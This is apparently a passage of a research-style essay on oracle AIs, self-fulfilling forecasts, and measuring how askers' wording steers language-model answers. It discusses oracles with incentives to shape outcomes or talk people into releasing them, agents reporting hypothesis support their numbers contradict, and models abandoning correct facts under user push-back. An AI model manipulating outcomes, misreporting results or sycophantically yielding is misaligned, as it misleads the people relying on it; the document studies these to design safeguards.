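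A designer might respond by having the program choose explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show how that could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program replies that he will certainly die soon. He believes it and kills himself, so the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the forecast was accurate. Yudkowsky's point was that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that someone still has to write a program that does only that. He didn't claim that this particular failure was certain.

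The example works because the program chooses its words by their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's tool chooses an action by its score and then describes it, which avoids the problem as long as the description follows a fixed format, such as a map. A plan for curing cancer can't be described that way. It has many consequences, so something has to decide which ones to mention, and whatever makes that decision can influence the person who approves the plan.

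In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern accepted that tool AIs were possible but argued that people wouldn't settle for them. People want directions only as a means of reaching their destination, he wrote. Waiting for human approval also slows things down. If approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. He described how people who played chess with computer help contributed less and less as the programs improved. Games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, and the players' main remaining job was to prepare the programs' opening moves. He also argued that a system that can choose its own data and experiments will learn better than one that can't.

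In the 2019 post that no longer reflects his thinking, Byrnes drew the opposite conclusion from the competition argument. He argued that people will always be tempted to build something more powerful than the safe version, so they will eventually have to agree on a limit. He thought a rule allowing an AI only to put pixels on a screen would be easier to check than a rule about how much an agent may do. A commenter objected that keeping humans technically in the loop might make little difference in practice.

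Karnofsky was right that software can separate predicting from acting, since the same model can answer in a chat window or act inside a loop. But connecting the two takes only a few lines of code, and Gwern was right that people would want to do it. The person asking therefore learns very little from the label "tool". She needs to know whether someone who can understand the plan, and can refuse it, will read it before anyone carries it out. She can also ask for forecasts instead of a plan. If the manager asks for the complaints, faults and sales expected from each action, and not which action is best, she still makes the choice herself and can see the problem with the hidden form in the figures.

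### When an answer changes the outcome

Navigation apps only answer questions, but Gwern points out that they change the traffic because drivers follow the answers. When an app correctly reports that a back street is empty, drivers can fill it within minutes. "Will this street be clear?" is a *self-affecting question*, one about an event that the answer can make more or less likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists such questions as a remaining concern even for an oracle that only tries to predict correctly.

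*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that the usual way of rewarding accuracy can fail to solve this problem. The usual way is to use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives an honest forecast the best expected score, assuming that forecasts don't affect events.

For example, suppose a show has a 30% chance of selling out if an oracle forecasts a 0% chance. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real chance by half a point, because people like going to popular shows. The only accurate forecast is 60%, since 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60. A common proper scoring rule uses squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% has an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If the oracle forecasts 100%, the real chance rises to 80%, and the expected error is 0.2 × 1², or 0.20. The false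 forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest forecast gets the best score) fails in some cases where the forecast affects the outcome. In their simulations, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. For yes-or-no questions, they found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to one that comes true, provided the oracle's influence has a known limit. They also proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. An oracle scored on public forecasts therefore has an incentive to shape events, even if nobody who questions it has that aim.

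### Forecasting a world where nobody reads the answer

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke removes that incentive. It earns a reward only in a rare "erasure", when nobody sees its answer, so its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. One company makes a profit of 6 if the oracle announces nothing. If the oracle announces a forecast *x*, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast:

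profit = 4.2 + 0.6x

The counterfactual oracle learns to forecast a profit of 6. Once people read that forecast, the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 7.8 would also be wrong, because the profit would then rise to 8.88. A forecast x comes true only if x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero when its answers were erased, but not when people read them.

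The two figures, 6 and 10.5, are answers to different questions. An accountant who used 6 to set next year's budget after the announcement would be badly wrong. An investor who only wanted to rank the companies could use the counterfactual forecasts, because in this model every company ends up with 1.3 times its forecast, so the order stays the same.

For a warning, people need the counterfactual forecast. Suppose the old road bridge has a 30% chance of failing this winter if nobody hears the forecast. If the town hears it and repairs the bridge, the chance drops to 1%. The 30% forecast no longer holds, which is a good result. An oracle that had to give a number that stayed true after people read it couldn't say 1%, because the town would then skip the repair. It might have to say something like 8%, which would worry the town just enough to do half the repair. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual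 Planning in AGI Systems*, makes the general point that warnings ought to be self-negating.

Under this design, the asker has to choose a question whose answer can be scored automatically. If she asks whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment whenever an erasure happens, or there will be no result to score the answer against. She also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle expected her to do that, it would forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

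Holtman proposed a version without real erasures, in which the oracle works out its answer inside a model of the world where people always see a blank screen. This avoids throwing answers away, but the system has to predict how people would react to a blank screen without having observed any such reactions. Holtman suggests basing the predictions on past occasions when people got an answer to an unrelated question, which would have been as uninformative as a blank screen.

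### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its makers believe to be safe. An oracle that can only say "yes" or "no" can hardly talk anyone into releasing it. People do read its answers before it gets its reward.

In this design, the list and the reward largely replace the wording of the question. Suppose the list, *L*, contains ten companies, and the oracle's reward for naming company *o* is

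R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the company's shares after a week. Naming the best performer earns 1, the second best 8/9 and the worst 0. Nobody has to write "Which of these shares will do best?", because the list and the formula already ask it. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out the aim without seeing the formula, so an asker could use it for goals of the "we'll know it when we see it" kind.

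They also suggest a way to ask which research project to fund. The asker funds the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its pick turns out. Her judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective, in which case the oracle is rewarded for matching her taste. Restricting the oracle to a short list of projects keeps dangerous messages out of its answer, but her goals can still shape the question. Similarly, the shopkeeper's question about whether to close the bridge at night or at weekends allowed only two answers but still reflected the shopkeeper's goals.

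Self-affecting questions remain a problem for this design because people see the answer. Suppose share A would rise by 4% and share B by 3%, and that being named adds five percentage points. If the oracle names B, B rises by 8% and beats A, so either answer earns the full reward. If being named added only half a point, A would be the only right answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise askers to keep to questions like the second, whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. They say the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

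The asker therefore has to write the list, set the reward and judge how strongly people will react. She also has to settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question. Even if each of 32 possible answers is safe on its own, two answers in a row can carry any of 1,024 messages, some of which may be unsafe. A loop that asks questions faster than anyone can score the answers loses most of the protection.

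### Several answers that would all come true

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual forecast describes a world the asker isn't in. The premise "assuming that I never learn this" is false, because she already knows she will read the answer. This matters when the outcome depends on what she believes. He adds that people consult oracles in order to be influenced by what they learn, so the influence isn't a fault.

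The objection is right about the accountant's budget but much weaker for the bridge, where the town wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. Many questions are like the budget, though, and for those the natural alternative is to require a forecast that stays true once people have read it. Several forecasts may meet that requirement. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A forecast of 0.1 proves accurate because money and effort then fall, and a forecast of 0.9 proves accurate because everyone then works harder. A forecast of 0.8 would also be accurate, but it is unstable, because a slightly higher or lower forecast would start a drift away from it.

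An honest oracle has no factual grounds for preferring one of these numbers. By picking one, it decides something about the founder's future that her question left open, and a system with hidden preferences could use that choice to pursue them. To address this, Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities chosen by a rule set in advance.

Write f(C) for the chance of success if the oracle reports the set *C*. Someone who reads a set may narrow it down and act on only part of it, so the rule requires that

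C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

In words, *C* must contain exactly those chances of success that could result from people acting on some part of *C*. These parts include the empty set, which stands for no answer. If several sets meet this condition, the oracle reports the smallest. A looser rule, requiring only that the result fall inside the reported set, wouldn't work. The single values 0.1 and 0.9 would both pass, so the oracle would again have to choose between them, and the useless answer "anywhere from 0 to 1" would always pass.

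The oracle can build the set step by step. If it gives no answer, the startup has, say, a 0.4 chance, so 0.4 goes into the set first. Announcing 0.4 would disappoint the investors and lower the chance to about 0.31, so the oracle adds 0.31. It then adds the chances that would result from announcing 0.31 alone and from announcing both numbers together, and continues until the set stops growing or barely changes. In Heitzig's calculation, the final set contains every number from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40.

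If the oracle may report only intervals, the answer is often simpler. Suppose that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and that the reaction to an interval always lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the single numbers in it. The interval then runs from the outcome if the oracle gives no answer to the value that repeated announcements would settle on. This is 0.1 to 0.4 for the startup and 6 to 10.5 for the company. The company's interval includes both the counterfactual forecast and the one that comes true.

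The startup's interval leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both would come true if announced. Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every such value and gives an interval of 0.10 to 0.90. He calls the choice between the two rules "a real modelling decision". Somebody has to make it before the founder asks, and her answer depends heavily on it. She might well abandon the business after reading the first interval, but she would learn almost nothing from the second.

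The answer also depends on the starting point. With no answer from the oracle, the chance was 0.4, below the tipping point at 0.8. If the founder had spent the previous month charming her investors, so that the chance without an answer was 0.85, the interval would run from 0.85 to 0.9. Investors' enthusiasm is a fact that affects the outcome, so this isn't steering, but it means an asker can influence the answer by what she does before asking, even when the oracle has no choice to make. In practice, only the report the oracle makes can be compared with a real outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to all the others.

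The founder might see three forecasts that would all come true and prefer the 0.9. She could then ask, "What should you announce to give us the best chance?" This is a means-end question in which the actions are announcements. On Heitzig's figures, the best announcement is that success is certain, which raises the real chance to 0.95. The oracle would have truthfully told her which false forecast would help her most, and she would only need to publish it.

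## Measuring how much of an answer comes from the asker

A split ballot can show that two wordings get different answers, but not how much wording matters compared with the facts. To judge whether an oracle mostly reflects the world or mostly reflects its askers, a tester has to vary both the wording and the facts.

### The procedure

Suppose a town council regularly asks an oracle how likely its building projects are to finish on budget, and a tester wants to know how much the council's mood affects the answers. She collects questions the council has asked, including some close calls. Then she writes several frames and puts every question in every frame, supplying the same facts each time. A gloomy frame might begin "The council is very worried about its building projects", a hopeful one might replace "worried" with "excited", and a neutral one would leave the mood out. She uses every frame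 with every question because, if only the library roof question had the gloomy frame, she couldn't tell whether a low estimate was due to the frame or the project.

She sends each query several times because a model's answers can vary by chance. She starts a new chat each time because a model that can see its earlier answers may make the later ones match, as survey respondents do. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with questions about logically linked events. When each question had its own chat, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures fell to 10% and Gemma 4 31B's to one case in 30. People who consult an oracle separately don't share a chat, so the results from separate chats are a better guide to the answers they get.

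Refusals need to be recorded separately, because an oracle that refuses a question in every frame gives the same reply each time without showing that its opinion is stable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which measures variation from chance with 10 random seeds and variation from wording with 30 prompt variants, therefore leaves the chance variation undefined when a question gets fewer than two valid replies.

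The tester can then write each answer as a sum:

Y(i, j, r) = μ + c(i) + f(j) + d(i, j) + e(i, j, r)

Y(i, j, r) is the answer to question *i* in frame *j* on repeat *r*, and μ is the average of all the answers. The content term c(i) is how far question *i*'s average lies from μ, and the frame term f(j) is how far frame *j*'s average lies from μ. The interaction d(i, j) is the extra effect frame *j* has on question *i* in particular. The chance term e(i, j, r) is the difference between the answer on one run and the average over many runs of the same question in the same frame.

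Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If every question appears in every frame equally often, the variances of the parts add up:

V(Y) = V(c) + V(f) + V(d) + V(e)

frame's share = (V(f) + V(d)) / V(Y)

The interaction belongs with the frame because it would vanish if everybody used the same one.

### Four projects in three moods

In this example, each mood moves every answer by 15 points, and chance plays no part.

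| Project | Gloomy | Neutral | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library roof | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Market hall | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Bus shelter | 65% | 80% | 95% |

The overall average is 50. The four projects' averages lie 30, 10, 10 and 30 points from it, so the content variance is (900 + 100 + 100 + 900) / 4 = 500. The frames' averages lie 15, 0 and 15 points from it, so the frame variance is (225 + 0 + 225) / 3 = 150. The frame's share is 150 / 650, or 23%. (A statistician who regards the projects and moods as samples from larger sets would divide by three and two instead, which gives 667, 225 and a share of 25%.)

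The interaction here is zero because the moods move all four answers equally. But suppose the council had asked how likely the market hall and the bus shelter were to run *over* budget, and got the same neutral answers of 60% and 80%. A hopeful mood would now lower those two answers and raise the other two. Each frame's average would be 50, so V(f) would be zero and all 150 would move into the interaction. A tester who looked only at the average effect of each frame would conclude that mood made no difference.

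Chance can bias her estimate in the other direction. Suppose repeated answers to the same query typically land about 15 points from their average, which adds a variance of 225. If she repeats each query many times, she can separate out this variance, and the frame's share is 150 / 875, or 17%. If she runs each query only once, most of this variance looks like an effect of the frame, and she gets a share of about 35%.

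### Why 23% understates the asker's power

Suppose the council builds any project with a better than 50% chance of finishing on budget. It builds the market hall and the bus shelter in the neutral frame, only the bus shelter in the gloomy frame, and everything except the library roof in the hopeful frame. Whoever chooses the frame can therefore reverse half of the decisions, those on the footbridge and the market hall, although the frame accounts for less than a quarter of the variance.

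The two figures differ because variance reflects every point of difference, while a decision depends only on whether an answer is above or below the threshold. The 60-point gap between the library roof and the bus shelter adds a lot to the content variance, but nobody was going to change their mind about either.

Easy questions can lower the frame's share of the variance without reducing the asker's influence on decisions. If the tester adds two projects whose answers are 0% and 100% whatever the asker's mood, the content variance rises to 1,167 and the frame variance falls to 100. The frame's share drops from 23% to 8%, but the asker can still reverse the same two decisions. A low share may therefore mean only that the test contained many easy questions. It makes sense to also report the number of reversed decisions and the threshold, since both depend on what people do with the answers.

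### Two precedents from psychology

Psychologists have made this kind of calculation for decades. An exam mark depends on the student, but also on the examiner and the questions. In 1963 Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced *generalizability theory*, a method for estimating how much each such source of variation, or facet, contributes. Testers can use the estimates to improve the next measurement. Suppose the four projects' answers had a chance variance of 25 alongside the frame variance of 150, and the tester treats her frames as a random sample of many possible ones. The average of 100 runs in a single frame would have an error variance of 150 + 25/100, a typical error of about 12 points, because repeating a query doesn't remove the effect of its wording. One run in each of five frames would have an error variance of (150 + 25) / 5, a typical error of about 6.

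Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the theory to language models. He simulated studies in which AI graders compared pairs of chatbot replies. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% confidence interval, calculated from one grader and one wording, contained the average over all graders and wordings only 78% of the time. It did so more often with 100 comparisons, because adding data narrowed the interval without moving it closer to that average.

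In the *multitrait-multimethod* approach, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, researchers also cross traits with methods, measuring each trait by every method. *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) gives the example of income from full-time, part-time and other jobs, taken once from an official register and once from a survey. For an oracle, the questions would be the traits and the frames the methods. Cote and Buckley (1987), in *Estimating Trait, Method, and Error Variance*, reviewed 70 published data sets of this kind and found that traits accounted, on average, for less than half of the variance, while method and error accounted for the rest.

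These studies rely heavily on correlations, which can miss steering altogether. The gloomy and hopeful answers about the four projects are 30 points apart, but they correlate perfectly because the order of the projects never changes.

### Shares that researchers have measured in language models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered test questions without changing the right answers, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding typing errors, stray quotation marks or emotional phrases. These changes accounted for about half of the variance in whether models answered correctly in most of the downloadable models, and more than a quarter in two older commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues ran each query only once, so they treat these shares as upper limits.

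The "half" is not the asker's share of the answer, because some changes in wording, such as typing errors, don't express a goal. When Romanou and colleagues measured the worst loss of accuracy within each type of change, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 0.4 points on average to paraphrases and 6.5 to changes such as typing errors. GPT-5 lost 5.7 and 9.3 points respectively.

On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, Romanou and colleagues attributed over half of the variance to wording, while Messing attributed only 2.7% to it. The gap is partly because Messing used four sensible versions of the prompt and no typing errors. Another difference is that Romanou and colleagues count every answer that switches between right and wrong, whereas Messing's percentage is for the average score over 200 questions, where switches in opposite directions mostly cancel out. The switches matter more to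 an asker with only one question. Like Messing, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which treats three common ways of prompting as a sample from a larger set, reports that prompts contributed little compared with other sources of variance.

### Pushing the same question both ways

None of these shares shows which way a frame pushes. The rates of Seo and colleagues for stated opinions do, but they need an answer key. Joy Bhalla and Kristina Gligorić designed *SWAY* for questions that don't have one. They add matched opinions to each question, such as "It is probably the case" and "It is probably not the case", and compare the answers:

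S = log₁₀ [ (P(yes | pushed towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes | pushed towards no) + τ) ]

Each *P* is the share of questions to which the model answers yes under that push, and τ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. A model that answers yes 60% of the time when pushed towards yes and 30% when pushed towards no scores log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of zero means that the direction of the push made no overall difference, and a negative score means that the model tended to contradict the user.

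Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 questions from each of three collections. On debate questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, the average score was 0.66 for Gemma 3 4B and −0.06 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the models judged which of two written answers was better, the averages ranged from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.35 for Mistral Large 3. Orders such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the most consistent effect.

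A very high score can depend on a single choice. Mistral scored 5.97 in one condition, which, with τ at one millionth, means it picked the answer about 93% of the time when pushed towards it and never under the other push. Picking it just once in 500 choices under the other push would have lowered the score to about 2.7, so the 5.97 isn't good evidence that the push made the answer almost a million times as likely. The score also depends on which answer the tester counts. In the example with 60% and 30%, counting "no" instead of "yes" gives log₁₀ (70/40), or 0.24.

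Because each *P* is a total over all the questions, *SWAY* can hide an interaction, as the frames' averages did for the council. If a push moves the model's answers in the intended direction on half of the questions and in the opposite direction on the other half, the score is zero. Bhalla and Gligorić point out that a model that ignored everything its users said would also get a low score, but would be useless to them.

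### Counting changed verdicts

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, measure how often a change of frame changes whether a model sides with the user. They wrote each situation in eight ways. One was neutral, one asked for an independent judgement, and the others added cues such as confidence, distress or a plea for reassurance. Each reply gets a 1 if it sides with the user uncritically and a 0 if it doesn't. The score for a situation is the share of pairs of replies with different labels:

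SPSS = k(8 − k) / 28

Here *k* is the number of replies that side with the user, and 28 is the number of pairs that eight replies can form. If one reply differs from the other seven, the score is 7/28, or 0.25. An even split gives the highest possible score, 16/28, or 0.57. The formula is exactly twice the variance of the eight labels (dividing by seven), so it repeats the variance calculation for one situation at a time.

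A model scores zero whether it flatters every user in all eight versions or never flatters anyone, so Huang and colleagues also report how often each model sides with the user in the neutral version and whether each cue raises or lowers that rate. Across nine downloadable models, asking for reassurance raised agreement with unsupported statements by 22 percentage points. Two paraphrases of the request raised it by 20, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular phrase. Expressing distress had almost no effect on agreement with those statements (−1 point in the original wording and +1 in the paraphrases), but it made models about 5 points more likely to take the user's side in a moral dispute.

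### A trader who cannot lose

Forecasts can be tested differently, because the probabilities of linked events must be consistent with each other whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such rules, including these four.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 100% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability |
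| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) |
| Condition | P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) |

One study counted it as a failure if a model gave 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation and paraphrase checks more than half the time. Filbry and colleagues found similar failures in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In separate chats, it gave 35% to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan by a certain date and 88% to no blockade, a total of 123%. It also gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% to a death toll that would "reach four figures".

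To say how bad a failure is, researchers imagine a trader who treats the forecasts as prices. Suppose an oracle gives the footbridge a 50% chance of finishing on budget and a 60% chance of not doing so. The trader sells a ticket on each outcome, and each ticket pays £1 if its outcome happens. She collects £1.10 and pays out £1 whatever happens to the footbridge. Her profit is 10p on two £1 tickets, or 5p per pound staked. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define the general measure as the best profit she can guarantee:

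profit = max over *b* of [ min over *w* of Σₖ bₖ (Mₖw − pₖ) ]

The stake bₖ is how much she bets on event *k*, negative if she bets against it, and the sizes of the stakes add up to at most one. Mₖw is 1 if event *k* happens in outcome *w* and 0 if it doesn't, and pₖ is the probability the model stated for event *k*. The profit equals the size of the smallest correction that would fix the forecasts, measured by the largest change to any single probability. For the footbridge, changing the forecasts to 45% and 55% would fix them, and each would move by 5 points.

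In one case, a model gave a 40.00% probability that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in a neighbouring range, but 81.67% that it would fall in either. If these probabilities were prices, a trader could buy bets on the two separate ranges, sell a bet on the combined range, and make about 1.1p per pound.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 overlapping events in each share's next-day return. The average profit from the incoherence in their answers ranged from 0.2p per pound for GPT-OSS-120B to 20p for Mistral Small 3.2. They then added irrelevant notes from the person asking to GPT-OSS-120B's queries. "My gut says the probability is around 70%" and "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" increased the profit most, but even a remark about having had coffee increased it significantly. Chance explains little of the model's incoherence, since 95% of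 its answers without such notes were the same on all five runs. Putting all 14 questions into one query almost eliminated the profit.

An asker can steer a forecast without giving this trader anything to exploit. If a hopeful frame raises the forecast that the footbridge will finish on budget from 40% to 55%, and lowers the forecast that it won't from 60% to 45%, the two still add up to 100%. A coherence test will therefore detect an asker's influence reliably only if it includes the same event in several frames. If a gloomy frame gives 25%, for example, the trader can buy at that price, sell at the hopeful price of 55%, and make 30p per pound.

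A forecast can pass the checks and still be inaccurate. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answered 50% would pass the negation and paraphrase checks. But in practice, more coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy.

### Where the measurements are weak

All of these results depend on which frames the tester wrote. Messing's figure of 2.7% for wording excludes a fifth version of the prompt, which mistakenly left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many of the models' replies were cut short. If he had kept that version and marked those replies wrong, wording would have accounted for 70%. He had a good reason to exclude it, but a tester who wanted a particular result could justify nearly any selection.

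Someone also has to judge whether the frames share the same content. Romanou and colleagues had an AI grader check samples of every kind of change and had three people check the riskiest ones, and 99.8% of the cases kept all the crucial information. Their standard was that the right answer stayed the same, which can't be applied to questions that have no agreed answer. The judgment can be difficult even for forecasting questions. Filbry and colleagues treat "Will courts block" a set of voting restrictions and "Will courts strike down" the restrictions as the same event, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen 2.5 32B gave blocking a 70% probability and striking down 60%. Their test counts this difference as a failure, although it looks sensible.

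Testers usually need another model to score prose answers, and graders disagree. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that differences between the items being scored accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in models' scores. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, the choice among three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

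Grading errors can also look like steering. For open-ended advice, Huang and colleagues used a grader that disagreed with human labels in 13.6% of clear cases. If it made errors at that rate independently on each reply, a model that never changed its behaviour would still score about 0.24. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.12 on those questions, so the grader probably makes the same mistake on replies about the same situation, or makes fewer mistakes than in the checked sample. Testers can avoid the problem by asking for a number or a yes or no when the question allows it.

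### Does any figure give the asker's share of the goals?

There appears to be no published estimate of how much of an oracle's effective objective comes from the asker. Variation in an oracle's answers is a poor guide to which outcomes those answers favour once people use them. Typing errors can produce a lot of variation that favours nobody. If training had left an oracle rating every project 10 points too high in every frame, the frame variance would be zero, but the council would still build too much.

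*SWAY* comes closest to measuring the asker's share of an answer, because its score has a direction. But Bhalla and Gligorić wrote the opinions themselves, and nobody acted on the answers. Estimating the asker's share would require a record of real questions as people worded them, what those people wanted, and what they did next. A researcher could then ask the same questions in neutral wording and count how many decisions changed in the asker's favour.

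Of the four projects, a clerk who wants everything built gets two from the neutral frame and three from the hopeful one, so her wording adds one project in four, the footbridge. Her share of the council's effective objective depends on how much the footbridge matters. If it costs more than the other three projects combined, a quarter is far too low an estimate of her share.

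## How far a determined asker can push the answer

A clerk who wants the council to build a footbridge doesn't have to accept the oracle's first answer. She can word the question ten ways and show the council only the most favorable reply. She can dispute a discouraging answer until it changes, or describe the footbridge as an existing town plan rather than a new one. None of this takes technical skill, and the oracle really did give the reply she shows people.

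### Keeping the best of ten replies

Say the oracle's estimate for a project varies from wording to wording along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each new wording is an independent draw from that curve. If the clerk tries *n* wordings and keeps the highest estimate, her average gain in points is

gain = 10 × m(n)

where m(n) is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten wordings m(n) is 1.54, so she gains about 15 points. Three wordings would already have gained her more than 8.

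The footbridge gets 40% in neutral wording, 10 points short of the council's 50% threshold. A single wording has about a 16% chance of adding those points, and the chance that at least one of *n* wordings does is 1 − 0.84ⁿ. The library roof gets 20%, which is 30 points short.

| Wordings tried | Average gain, in points | Chance of getting the footbridge past 50% | Chance for the library roof |
|---|---|---|---|
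| 1 | 0 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 29% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 11.6 | 58% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 15.4 | 82% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 18.7 | 97% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 25.1 | over 99% | 13% |

The council can't tell from the reply whether the oracle gives 55% every time or the clerk picked the 55% from ten replies. The only evidence of her selection is in the nine replies she threw away. If she admitted to ten attempts, the council could at least subtract 15 points from the 55%.

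In practice, the answers to different wordings are rarely independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the average gain from trying ten wordings would fall to 11 points. But a clerk who learns as she goes can do better than one who picks wordings at random. Once she notices that "investment" gets higher estimates than "spending", she can use "investment" in every later version.

An asker may push the answer without realising it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. For most of the models, the published test score was higher than the median score across a range of plausible prompts. The paper notes that a developer may have reported the prompt that worked best without intending to game the test.

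### Choosing a prompt for its conclusion

Social scientists often have a language model label thousands of texts, for instance by marking each sentence of a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing. They then use the labels to compare groups of texts. A researcher who wants a particular result can keep changing the prompt until the comparison gives that result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this could work. Their title alludes to "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

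Researchers collected 37 labelling tasks that already had human labels and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about them. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, then checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions as the human ones.

For 94.4% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and some combination reversed it for 68.3%. Using only the seven best models, a researcher could still have invented a difference in 69.7% of cases and hidden one in 68.1%.

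These rates assume the asker has at least 90 combinations to choose from, or at least 35 with the seven best models. Each of those seven models on its own found a false difference about 26 to 30% of the time. If 35 combinations made such mistakes independently, at least one would almost always produce the false result, but this happened for only about 70% of hypotheses. The combinations must therefore share many of their mistakes, so each extra attempt helps the asker less than it would if the mistakes were independent.

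An honest researcher also runs a high risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. If she picked a prompt at random, GPT-4o would miss about 32% of real differences, reverse 4%, and report a false difference in 26% of the cases where there was none. Baumann and colleagues combine these into an overall risk of about 31%, compared with 50% for the smallest models and about 62% for conclusions drawn at random. Some of these errors are technicalities, where a result was just significant with human labels and just short of significance with the model's. But errors were also common among clear-cut results. All 18 models are now old, and better ones probably make fewer mistakes, since risk fell as models improved.

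Those figures are for a researcher who can switch models as well as prompts. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) gives a case where only the prompt changed. A Mistral model labelling the stance of texts about abortion marked 37.1% of them "against" when the prompt emphasised safety, and 53.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A researcher could defend either prompt, though both results were well below the 67.5% in the human labels.

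A better style of prompt offers little protection. Baumann and colleagues found that giving examples or more detail accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in errors that their analysis could explain. That figure is an average over thousands of results, so it can't tell us much about how far one prompt can move one result.

Readers of a published study can seldom tell whether the researchers steered the model toward an answer. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers report their choice of model and settings inconsistently. Some test several prompts first, which is harmless if they keep the one that best matches human labels on a sample, but not if they keep the one that best supports their hypothesis. As a safeguard, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to a prompt before the model that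 will answer it is released.

An asker may also get a favourable verdict without changing the figures. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), coding agents analysed data and wrote conclusions, some with instructions to find support for a hypothesis. With that instruction, one agent's estimates hardly changed, but it nearly always reported support in its conclusions. It quoted a decision rule it had set beforehand in 10 of 20 conclusions without the instruction, but in only two of 20 with it. A council that read only the last paragraph of such a report would see the verdict the asker wanted, even though the numbers a few pages earlier contradicted it.

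### Arguing until the answer changes

Instead of rewording her question, the clerk can object to the answer. UNESCO and University College London published a test of this in *Can we trust AI on climate information?* (November 2026). The whole project covered up to 33 models, nine sets of climate and environmental data and 656 questions about climate policy, as Das (2026) reported in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*. To test objections, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with plain disagreement, then with a claim of expertise, and then with made-up evidence. Every model backed down, and some endorsed claims such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), which carries the UN's own news story.

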